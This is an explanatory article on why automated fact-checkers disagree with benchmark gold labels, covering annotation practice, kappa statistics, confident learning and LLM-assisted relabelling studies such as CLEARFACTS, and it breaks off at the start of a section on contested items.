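# When an automated fact-checker disagrees with a benchmark label: telling model error from a faulty or contested label

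## What a disagreement between a verifier and a label can mean

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a statement. A verifier is a program that attempts this automatically: it takes a claim, with or without evidence attached, and returns a verdict. Researchers test verifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of claims that people have already given verdicts. The recorded verdict for a claim is its gold label. When the verifier's verdict differs from the gold label, the usual scoring counts an error by the verifier. Often that is correct, but sometimes the annotators made the mistake, and sometimes the claim is worded so that careful people can't agree on a verdict.

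The usual form of the task comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of 185,445 claims. Annotators made the claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators who did not know the original sentence then marked each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage pipeline that later became standard. A retriever picks the documents most relevant to the claim from a collection, and a verifier predicts one of the three labels from the claim and those documents. Some benchmarks have a fourth label. AVeriTeC, which uses real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had verified, adds "conflicting evidence" (*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, 2026).

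The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims on which the verdict matches the gold label. Many papers prefer macro F1. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the verifier is right when it uses that label) and recall (how many of the claims with that gold label it catches), and macro F1 is the plain average over the labels. The two scores can differ widely when one label is much more common than the others. On a two-label benchmark where three quarters of the claims are labeled true, a verifier that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 75% but a macro F1 of only 0.43. Both scores are calculated as if every gold label were correct. If one label in ten is wrong, a verifier that never errs has an accuracy of 90%, while one that reproduces all the annotators' mistakes and is otherwise right scores 100%.

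### The same claim under different evidence

In some benchmarks, the verifier checks a claim against a document that comes with it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as deciding whether a statement is attributable to a given document. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) told the verifiers to use only the supplied evidence. Under such rules, a false claim can deserve the label "supported", because the document may be wrong.

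In other benchmarks, the verifier has to search the open web or the research literature, and the verdict is meant to hold in general, which makes labeling harder. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact, a benchmark of 1,409 scientific claims, and labeled pairs of a claim and a paper's abstract. They argued that a global truth label for a scientific claim would require a systematic review by a team of experts.

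A verifier that searches the literature can disagree with a label based on a single abstract. One SciFact claim says that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract reports such events among current users at 0.83 times the rate among non-users, so the gold label is "supports". *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) ran a literature-searching verifier on the claim. The verifier returned "false", citing newer studies with longer follow-up that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The label is right about the abstract. It is less clear whether the verifier is right about the claim itself, since the newer findings concern a broader set of conditions, such as high blood pressure, and the claim is about serious events.

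The effect is large even when the evidence comes from closely related sources. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) twice labelled 800 claims that peer reviewers had made about manuscripts. Each time, the same two language models assigned the labels and a human settled their disagreements. When the labellers read the discussion between authors and reviewers, they labelled 84 claims "not determined", compared with 359 when they read the manuscript instead. The two sets of labels agreed on 175 of the 800 claims.

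A verifier and a label can also disagree because they rely on evidence from different dates or sources. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, point out that a label for "Alice is the CEO of Company X" is well defined only at a stated time. They built a Japanese benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, from language models' answers to 85 questions, and judged that the answers to 46% of those questions could change. They therefore attached a reference date to every label and admitted evidence only from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains. On a benchmark without a reference date, the label holds for the time when the annotator searched, and the verifier has no access to that date.

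### How people make gold labels

Much of the labelling in language research is done by non-expert crowd workers following short guidelines, which keeps costs down. FEVER used 50 annotators. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), FEVER's makers had more senior annotators review 1% of the data, measured agreement among five annotators on 4% of the claims, and re-validated 227 examples themselves. The great majority of the labels received none of these checks.

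Specialised claims need different annotators. For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues used three experts in language processing along with undergraduates and graduate students in the life sciences, none of whom verified claims they had written. For *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023) had ten colleagues, from master's students to professors, label claims extracted from ChatGPT's answers. Working in pairs, they labelled the claims independently, then discussed their differences to reach agreement, with help from a third rater. They discarded the cases they could not resolve.

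When annotators give a claim several verdicts, a rule has to combine them into one, and the common choice is majority vote. Niwa and colleagues modified it by letting a "supported" or "refuted" from any of their three annotators override "not enough information", reasoning that this annotator had found evidence the others had missed. They used a vote only to decide between "supported" and "refuted". The rule is sensible, but it allows one annotator's misreading of a page to outweigh two correct verdicts of "not enough information".

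Researchers who reuse a benchmark often reduce its graded scale to two labels. Huang and colleagues did this to test their verifier. ExpertQA, a benchmark of language models' answers to experts' questions, has a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", and they kept only the two ends. For Factcheck-Bench, they followed an earlier conversion that counts "supported" and "partially supported" as true, counts "refuted" as false, and drops "not supported". This left 472 true claims and 159 false ones.

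Such conversions can create disagreements by themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, paired with evidence that mentions only that he is CEO. The evidence partially supports the claim, so the conversion would label it true. On Huang and colleagues' own benchmark, a sentence with any unsettled part counts as inconclusive, and therefore as unsupported. A verifier that applied this second rule would lose points against labels made under the first, even if it read every claim and its evidence correctly.

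Some benchmarks also include a gold rationale, the recorded evidence or explanation for the label. In SciFact, a rationale is a minimal set of sentences from the abstract that a domain expert could reasonably take to imply the claim or, if the claim is refuted, its denial. Anyone who doubts a SciFact label can therefore look up the sentences behind it. Factcheck-Bench attaches five snippets of evidence to each claim, with a note on whether each supports or refutes it, but Huang and colleagues did not regard these as a rationale for the verdict. They also found nothing in ExpertQA that they could use as one.

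### What agreement statistics measure

Makers of benchmarks usually defend their labels by reporting how far annotators agreed. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would still coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two annotators.

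Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues found that their automated labels matched a human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims. The human labels were spread over four categories (77, 107, 78 and 38 claims). If the automated labels had the same spread, chance alone would produce about 28% agreement, and κ = (0.903 − 0.277) / (1 − 0.277), or 0.87, which is the value they report. With two labels split as unevenly as in the converted Factcheck-Bench, chance agreement would be 62%, and the same 90.3% would give a kappa of only 0.74. Kappas from benchmarks with different label sets are therefore hard to compare. The two full sets of Peerify labels agreed barely more often than chance. They matched on 175 of the 800 claims, while chance would have produced about 163 matches, so kappa was roughly 0.02.

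Thorne and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 for FEVER, and Wadden and colleagues reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on 232 pairs that a second annotator labelled independently. Researchers in the field treat such values as respectable, but they show only that the labels are fairly repeatable, not that they are correct. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes the case in which both annotators make the same mistake on an ambiguous claim, which raises kappa. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different specialism tended to defer to the first, which can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

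It also matters what the second annotator sees. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, and all the label sets agreed on 94% of them, but the new annotators were given the same passage that the original label was based on. This tests how people read the passage, but it cannot reveal a better source that the first annotators overlooked. Kappa also measures agreement across a whole sample, so a high value is weak evidence that the label on a single disputed claim is correct.

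### One claim, several explanations

Factcheck-Bench contains the claim "Lawson was first established in 1975", with the gold label "true". The verifier of Huang and colleagues returned "false".

Lawson is a chain of convenience stores in Japan. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the supermarket company Daiei founded it as a subsidiary in 1975 and that its first store opened that June in Toyonaka, near Osaka, so by this account the label is correct. But the name comes from an older American business. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Lawson's Dairy Stores*, J.J. Lawson opened a retail counter at his milk plant in Cuyahoga Falls, Ohio, in 1939, and the Japanese stores began as a partnership between Daiei and the American firm. This history would make the verifier correct instead. Huang and colleagues re-examined the claim and gave it a new verdict of "false", but they noted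 that the claim is underspecified and is correct if "Lawson" means the Japanese company.

If the original question had been about Japanese convenience stores and the verifier had ignored that, the disagreement would clearly be a model error, meaning that the verifier was wrong and the label was correct. Such an error may come from the verifier's search for evidence as much as from its judgment of it. Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved documents with evidence chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

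A gold label counts as an error only if it is wrong under the benchmark's own guidelines. Factcheck-Bench has clearer examples than Lawson, such as its "false" label for "Abacus computing doesn't need large amounts of energy", which is hard to defend on any ordinary reading. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes among careless mislabelling of this sort, guidelines too vague to determine an answer, and legitimate disagreement over what a text means.

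The Lawson claim fits none of these neatly because it lacks a detail. It would be true with "in Japan" added and false with "in Ohio". A claim is underspecified when it lacks a place, date or referent on which the verdict depends. Wang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by having annotators rewrite each claim so that a reader could check it without the surrounding text, which suggests that the error occurred before anyone chose a label. The obvious alternative is to give the verifier the surrounding text, but this can push its verdicts toward "supported". When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, the share of claims that one open model marked "supported" rose from 54% to 93%.

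An ambiguous claim may be fully detailed and still allow more than one defensible verdict. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say it doesn't, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does, and no extra fact about Ed would settle the question.

Other sentences are unverifiable because evidence cannot decide them. Factcheck-Bench gives the verdict "false" to the claim that China's Olympic success has been remarkable since the 1980s. The medal counts can be checked, but whether they are remarkable is a judgment. Niwa and colleagues labeled 175 of their 1,913 claims "unevaluable" for this reason and left them out of the scoring.

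Finally, the verifier and the annotators may have relied on different evidence, or the evidence may have changed between their verdicts, as with the ADHD claim. Each verdict can then be correct given the evidence it was based on.

To tell these causes apart, researchers chiefly use re-annotation, in which someone labels the claim again from scratch, and adjudication, in which someone chooses between the existing verdicts, usually after reading the reasons for each. Either can be blind, meaning the person does not know which verdict came from the benchmark and which from the verifier. Huang and colleagues use the term annotation divergence for any disagreement where re-examination does not confirm the gold label. This wide category includes the abacus, Lawson and China's medals cases, though only the abacus case is a straightforward mistake by the annotators.

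Sorting these disagreements matters because researchers rank verifiers by their benchmark scores. Seo and colleagues found that roughly 16% of the items in a pool drawn from 14 benchmarks were mislabelled or ambiguous. After they corrected or removed those items, the small verifier MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Developers also use verifiers to supply the reward signal when they train other models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that random errors in that signal do much less harm than wrong labels that correlate with the trained model's own mistakes.

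Researchers have drawn five conclusions from these disagreements. Some regard wrong labels as defects to find and correct, after which the benchmark can be used again. Others hold that certain claims have no single right label, and that a benchmark should preserve the range of careful human verdicts. A third group faults the claims themselves, and would rewrite or discard them before anyone labels them. A more recent proposal is to keep every label open to challenge and revise it whenever a verifier produces better evidence. Opponents of these approaches would keep the original labels for scoring, because an audit that looks only at disagreements can raise a verifier's score but never lower it.

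## The view that wrong labels should be found and corrected

Researchers who want to correct gold labels argue that the labels, like any other data set, contain mistakes, some of which anyone can demonstrate by rereading the evidence. They see little sense in continuing to score verifiers against a label after someone has shown it to be wrong.

The case for correcting labels is strongest where wrong labels are as common as the mistakes of the systems under test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) cites the example of CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for recognising names in text. Researchers who corrected it in 2020 found that the test labels had an error rate comparable to that of the best models. On such a benchmark, a gain in score may mean only that a model imitates the annotators more closely.

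Wrong labels also spread, because people often build new benchmarks out of old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced some of the errors in current benchmarks to labels copied unchanged from older datasets. Fact verification is exposed to this problem too, since 11 of the 14 benchmarks that Seo and colleagues pooled came from a single earlier collection, LLM-AggreFact.

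The main obstacle to correcting wrong labels is the labour involved. Relabelling a whole benchmark takes about as much work as labelling it the first time, so most research on correction is about how to choose which labels to check.

### Confident learning

One influential method uses a model's probabilities to pick out suspicious labels. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) take a data set with labels of unknown quality, train a model on some of the items and use it to predict the labels of the rest. They repeat this until every item has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Each prediction gives a probability for every possible label.

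A simple rule would be to suspect every item whose most probable label differs from the recorded one. That works badly when the model is more confident about some labels than about others, so Northcutt and colleagues set a separate threshold for each label. The threshold for label j is the model's average probability for j over the n_j items that carry that label:

t_j = (1 / n_j) × Σ p(j | x), summed over the items x labelled j

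An item whose recorded label is not j becomes a suspected error if its probability for j reaches t_j. If an item reaches the thresholds of several labels, the method takes the most probable of them as the likely true label.

Suppose a benchmark has ten claims. Five carry the label "supported", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20 for that label, so the threshold for "supported" is 0.76. The other five carry the label "refuted", with probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.35 for it, so the threshold for "refuted" is 0.60. The claim with 0.20 for "supported" has 0.80 for "refuted", which is above 0.60, so the method flags it. The claim with 0.35 for "refuted" has 0.65 for "supported", which is below 0.76, so the method doesn't flag it, although the simple rule would have. This model often gives high probabilities for "supported", so 0.65 isn't much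 evidence that the claim should have that label.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds exactly the wrong labels if certain conditions hold. The model's probabilities can be off only within limits, and the chance of a wrong label must depend only on an item's true class. In their example, annotators are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the assumption also means that every leopard picture is equally likely to be mislabeled. This assumption fits fact verification poorly, because annotators will presumably mislabel a true claim that requires combining three documents more often than a true claim about a birth date.

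Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Five crowd workers checked each flagged item, or each item in a sample for the two largest datasets. They said whether the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither fitted. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the recorded label. On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong.

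This definition of an error is broad. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the workers failed to confirm 725 of 1,310 flagged labels, but a majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of those 725. No answer had a majority for the other 552. Some of those 552 labels may well be wrong, but a split among five crowd workers doesn't establish that.

Confident learning can also miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared it with a full review of 40,000 test pages from a collection of scanned documents. The reviewers found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. One likely cause is that a model trained on flawed labels learns the annotators' regular mistakes and gives them high probabilities.

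### Language models as detectors

A general-purpose language model can check a label without any training on the benchmark, so it has less opportunity to learn the benchmark's mistakes. An early example is SAFE, a verifier that splits a long answer into single facts and checks each one with web searches. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) compared SAFE's verdicts with crowd workers' labels on about 16,000 facts and found that they agreed 72% of the time. The researchers then re-examined a random sample of 100 disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 of them.

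The researchers based that judgment on their own searches of the open web, whereas the crowd workers had labelled the facts from Wikipedia. Some of the rejected labels may therefore have been correct given the evidence the workers had. The sample is also small enough that sampling error alone would allow a true share anywhere from about 67% to 83%. Even so, the result made it hard to keep assuming that the verifier is usually wrong when it disagrees with a label.

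In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test on the TRUE benchmark. Each item in TRUE has a source text, a second text and a label for whether the second is consistent with the first. The researchers drew 160 items from each of four of its datasets, which cover summaries (MNBM), dialogue (BEGIN), fact verification (VitaminC) and paraphrases (PAWS). GPT-4 and PaLM 2 labelled every item under four prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. They took the label with the higher average as the ensemble's verdict and used that average as a measure of confidence.

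Two of the researchers then relabelled the items on which the ensemble and the original label differed. They worked independently on shuffled items and saw neither label. At first they agreed on only 75.7% of the items (Fleiss' kappa 0.49), which suggests that disputed items are hard even for people who know the guidelines well. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 93.2%. More than two thirds of the changes went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one researcher had spotted a discrepancy that the other missed.

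The relabelling produced these error rates. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Label wrong | Share of disputed labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

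In total, about 84 of the 182 disputed labels, slightly less than half, were wrong. Many of the errors are obvious. One source text in BEGIN describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but annotators marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it. In PAWS, annotators accepted a paraphrase that turned a man's twin, Charles, into his "twin father".

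The ensemble's confidence helps reviewers decide which labels to check first. When it exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong. Using ordinary crowd workers for the second look would have saved money but produced unreliable labels. Nahum and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 400 items, and the workers agreed barely more often than chance (kappa 0.07), even after the researchers threw out about half of the submissions for poor quality.

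Correcting the labels changed the models' scores and rankings. The researchers ranked nine models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen consistent item higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. All seven language models given only a prompt improved by 12% to 15%. GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and from third place to first. But DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned on other items with the original labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth.

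The reason for that drop is perhaps the best argument for correction. Of the test items with wrong labels, 58% were in fact consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 marked only 36% as consistent, about the same share as on the other items. It had learned the annotators' tendency to answer "inconsistent" too often, which raised its score on the uncorrected test set. The rise in GPT-4's and PaLM 2's scores is weaker evidence, because a label could change only if the two models' joint verdict had contradicted it. But GPT-4o and the open models Llama 3 and Mistral, which were not in the ensemble, improved by similar amounts.

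Nahum and colleagues also tried correcting the training data without human review, by flipping the labels that the ensemble contradicted with high confidence. Models fine-tuned on the relabeled data performed up to 4% better, while flipping randomly chosen labels brought no such gain. This suggests that an imperfect detector can be good enough for training data, but a test set needs more care because people read its scores as facts about the models.

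### The audit behind CLEARFACTS

Seo and colleagues applied the same idea to fact verification on a larger scale, and they allowed for disputes in which neither side is plainly wrong. They used a language model to remove statements it classed as unverifiable, which left 1,749 items, each a statement paired with a document. About half had the gold label "attributable", meaning that the document supports the statement, and the rest had "not attributable".

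Four verifiers (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict on every item and wrote out their reasoning. At least one of them contradicted the gold label on about 40% of the items, or roughly 700.

The next step reduced this number by screening the reasoning. Three automated judges, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, evaluated the arguments for the contrary verdicts. One assessed whether the verifier had checked every part of the statement, another whether the reasoning led logically to the verdict, and the third whether each step was sound. All three judges approved 344 items, or 19.7% of the pool, and only these stayed in. The rejected items kept their original labels.

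Five of the researchers then went through these 344 items by hand, two to each item, at about four minutes per item. They saw the document, the statement and the verifier's reasoning, and they answered two questions: whether the reasoning was correct, and whether anything in it was debatable. A fixed rule turned the four answers into a category:

| Is the reasoning correct? | Is anything debatable? | Category | Items |
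|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | Both say no | Mislabelled | 117 |
| Both say no | Both say no | Model error | 68 |
| Any other combination of answers | | Ambiguous | 159 |

At first the annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the items. Before settling the categories, they reviewed the cases that might contain slips. These included 106 of the 344 items, nearly a third, on which one annotator had called the reasoning correct, the other had called it incorrect, and neither had seen anything debatable. An annotator's judgment that an item leaves no room for disagreement is evidently not good evidence that it leaves none.

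After the review, Seo and colleagues counted 117 items (6.7% of the original pool) as mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) as ambiguous. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous items to a separate set, GRAYFACTS, sorted by the main source of the ambiguity. The remaining 1,590 items make up the CLEARFACTS benchmark.

The largest group, at 37.7%, is contextual, meaning that the document leaves something out or refers to it only indirectly. In one case the statement describes the photographer Terry Richardson, but the document mentions only a photographer called Richardson. Another 29.6% are linguistic, meaning that a word or sentence can be read in several ways. In one example, a betting company tweeted an offensive joke, deleted it and said it had meant no offence. It is debatable whether this counts as the apology described in the statement.

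Knowledge-level ambiguity makes up 20.1%. In these cases, the verdict depends on a fact that isn't in the document and that a reader may or may not know. For example, one statement says that the Araona language uses the Spanish ñ, but the document lists only the phonetic symbol for that sound. Numerical ambiguity, which concerns rounding and precision, makes up 10.1%, and the remaining 2.5% fit none of these groups.

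### Reading the three counts

Verifiers were at fault in 68 of the 344 disputed items that passed the screening, or about a fifth, but their share across all disputed items is probably higher. The judges passed only disagreements that came with a good argument, and a verifier that is wrong will more often argue badly. Roughly 350 other disputed items failed the screening, and no person examined them. If the verifiers were wrong on all of those, they would be at fault in about 60% of all disputed items. An item counts as disputed if any one of four verifiers disagreed with the gold label, so neither figure is the error rate of a particular verifier.

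The judges also approved some poor arguments. All 68 model errors had passed all three judges. In 47.1% of these errors, the verifier had overlooked a detail of the statement, which the completeness judge should have caught. In another case, a document listed the results of a vaccine trial with 14 people in the vaccine group. GPT-4o counted 13, calculated the difference in infection rates as 0.615, and rejected a statement giving the correct figure, 0.643. Judges that let such mistakes through may also have rejected sound arguments against wrong labels, and those labels would still be in CLEARFACTS.

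The count of 159 ambiguous items needs as much caution, because the rule treats an item as ambiguous whenever the annotators could not settle it together. One annotator's doubt about a minor point is enough. In Seo and colleagues' example of numerical ambiguity, the document puts the average weight of American men at 197.9 pounds, and the statement says "around 198 pounds". GPT-4o called this attributable. Since the item was in dispute, the gold label must have been "not attributable", which is hard to defend because "around" covers a difference of a tenth of a pound. This looks like an ordinary label error that was classed as ambiguous because someone noticed that the two numbers differ.

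Wrong labels could also have been counted as model errors. The instructions told annotators to answer "incorrect" if the verifier's conclusion was right but its reasoning had a significant flaw. The benchmark has only two labels, so if a verdict contradicts the gold label and is correct, the label is wrong. But if two annotators agreed that the argument was flawed and saw nothing debatable, they would have recorded a model error under this rule. Seo and colleagues don't report how often this happened. For both reasons, 117 is more likely to be too low than too high as a count of the wrong labels among the 344, although the annotators saw only the verifier's side of the argument.

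It is harder to estimate how many wrong labels remain among the items nobody examined. Seo and colleagues thought there were few, based on preliminary experiments. Audits of other benchmarks differ on how many errors flagging misses. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used a statistical method that compares many models' answers to find suspicious items. It found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the unflagged ones. At the 3% rate, the 1,405 unexamined items in CLEARFACTS would contain about 40 more problems. But the reviewers of RVL-CDIP found that automatic flagging had missed most of the wrong labels. Only a random sample of the unexamined items could show which result CLEARFACTS is closer to.

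### Scores before and after correction

Seo and colleagues scored nine verifiers on the original labels, on CLEARFACTS and on GRAYFACTS. They used the original labels for GRAYFACTS, and sensibly left out the four verifiers that had nominated the disputed items. The figures are macro F1 scores, with ranks in brackets.

| Verifier | Before correction | CLEARFACTS | GRAYFACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
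| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 (9) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 (5) |
| Llama3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 (8) |
| Llama3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

Every score rises by 8 to 13 points, but the only change in order is that MiniCheck falls behind three larger models. MiniCheck had led o1 by 0.7 points and now trails it by 4.2. It is only half a point from fourth place, which is too little to mean much on 1,590 items.

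The explanation for DeBERTa-v3's fall doesn't apply to MiniCheck, which wasn't trained on these benchmarks' labels. The GRAYFACTS results suggest a different one. MiniCheck called 56% of the ambiguous items attributable, while o1 called about 85% attributable. The original labels for these items were mostly "not attributable", so MiniCheck, the stricter verifier, agreed with them more often. It lost that advantage once the ambiguous items were removed. MiniCheck deserved the advantage only if strictness was right for those items, which the researchers themselves say have no clear answer.

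Random guessing would score higher on GRAYFACTS than every verifier in the table, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama scores higher than o1. Seo and colleagues suspect that the source benchmarks follow different conventions for borderline cases. That may contribute, but the selection of the items would produce low scores anyway. An item could enter GRAYFACTS only if a strong verifier had contradicted its label, and other strong verifiers tend to reach the same verdicts. A weaker or differently trained model has less in common with the four verifiers used to select the items, so it agrees with the labels more often. A low score on GRAYFACTS is therefore weak evidence about how well a verifier handles ambiguity.

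Two other results from the same study are more informative because they don't depend on the labels. The two best verifiers, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85.3% of CLEARFACTS but only 69.2% of GRAYFACTS. Some of that gap also comes from selection, since GRAYFACTS consists entirely of disputed items. The effect of the prompt is harder to explain by selection. Without examples, o3-mini called 82% of the contextually ambiguous items attributable, but only 47% after Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt. One would expect such a large change if many of these items are borderline.

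Work on other tasks also suggests that correcting labels changes scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored models on a sample of difficult images from ImageNet-Hard, accepting corrected labels as well as the original ones. The best model gained 10.5 points, and the rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) found that correction did not change the rankings on two image benchmarks. However, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more closely than smaller ones, and the study calculated that a moderate increase in the share of mislabelled images would put the wrong model ahead.

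Correcting labels, then, will often make no difference to someone choosing between two verifiers, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know how good a verifier is. In an extreme example, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, two benchmarks for translating English sentences into formal logic, and found annotation errors in about 42% of each. The accuracy of leading language models was 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected versions.

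### When nobody can prove the label wrong

Correction projects differ in how they handle disputes they can't resolve. Seo and colleagues removed such items. This makes the test cleaner but excludes claims on which people hesitate, and a verifier will have to check many of those in practical use. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and call for separate tests on ambiguous claims.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, requires proof that an answer is wrong before changing it. A capable system disagreed with the answer key on roughly 95 questions that involve counting or listing, but the authors could not show that the key was wrong, so they kept those answers and documented each dispute. This protects the benchmark from a persuasive but mistaken model. It also leaves in place any wrong answer that is difficult to disprove, and the authors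 regard the error rates for counting and listing questions as the least trustworthy in the benchmark.

The policy affects the scores. If Seo and colleagues had kept the 159 ambiguous items with their original labels, about one item in eleven would have had a label that most of the verifiers in the table contradict. Most of the verifiers would then have scored several points lower than they did on CLEARFACTS.

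Later papers use CLEARFACTS as a benchmark for new systems, with its corrected labels as the answer key. *SEVA* (2026) uses all 1,590 items to analyse the errors of a trained verification agent. *TriQua* (2026) reports F1 scores of 86.2 and 87.6 for two recent Qwen3.5 models with worked examples in the prompt, close to the 88.7 that o1 reached in the original study. The remaining errors may be real mistakes on hard items, or some may come from wrong labels that the audit missed. Another round of relabelling could settle this, but only if it included items that no verifier had disputed.

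Later auditors can check corrected labels more easily if the correctors have published their reasons. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes lexEN, a corrected benchmark whose makers hold that an audited benchmark needs a single defensible label for each item. But they also released every reviewer's choice and the reason for it, so anyone who doubts the single label can score systems against the full range of human answers.

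## The view that some claims have no single right label

Some researchers don't accept that an audited benchmark needs one defensible label per item. They argue that careful people will disagree on some items, however many are asked, and that a single gold label hides this disagreement. On such an item, a verifier can contradict the label even when neither the verifier nor the annotators made a mistake.

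Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators who are giving their best judgment. An error, by contrast, comes from something like a lapse of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the two sides can't both be right. A single label suits questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", on which nearly everyone agrees, but Plank objects to using one for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. *Position* (2026) goes further and treats every ground truth as a human construction, but benchmarks have a problem even if only some claims lack a single right label. Fact-checking involves both kinds of question, since nearly everyone can agree on a date of birth but not on whether a company's tweet amounts to an apology.

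Most of the evidence for this view comes from natural language inference (NLI), where annotators assume a premise is true and decide whether a hypothesis is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). If the premise is the evidence and the hypothesis is the claim, these labels are close to FEVER's three. But NLI guidelines tend to be looser than those for fact verification, so the amount of variation in annotators' labels may differ in fact verification.

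### Differences that persist

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and asked 50 crowd workers to rate each pair on a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). They removed workers who agreed unusually poorly with others or who rated too few pairs. This left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

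If workers differ only through noise, their ratings of a pair should scatter around one value, but if the pair has two readings, the ratings should form two clusters. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several curves to the rest. Then they checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. When the mixture used more than one curve, it usually predicted better. In 20% of the pairs, the second cluster carried more than a fifth of the weight. The reading of one such pair depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs, though, showed consensus around one value.

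The researchers tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences lack context, which readers fill in differently. They showed workers new pairs as single words, as sentences, or with a full paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The researchers acknowledge that longer texts also tire people, and their measure of separate clusters was not significantly higher for paragraphs than for sentences. Still, the result suggests that more context may not settle the contextually ambiguous items in GRAYFACTS.

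An item can have more than one reading even when annotators largely agree on its label. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, looked at hypotheses that add a detail to the premise. In one item, 97 of 100 annotators accepted the added words "said the report". In another, only 7 accepted "all year round".

### Discarding contested items or keeping them

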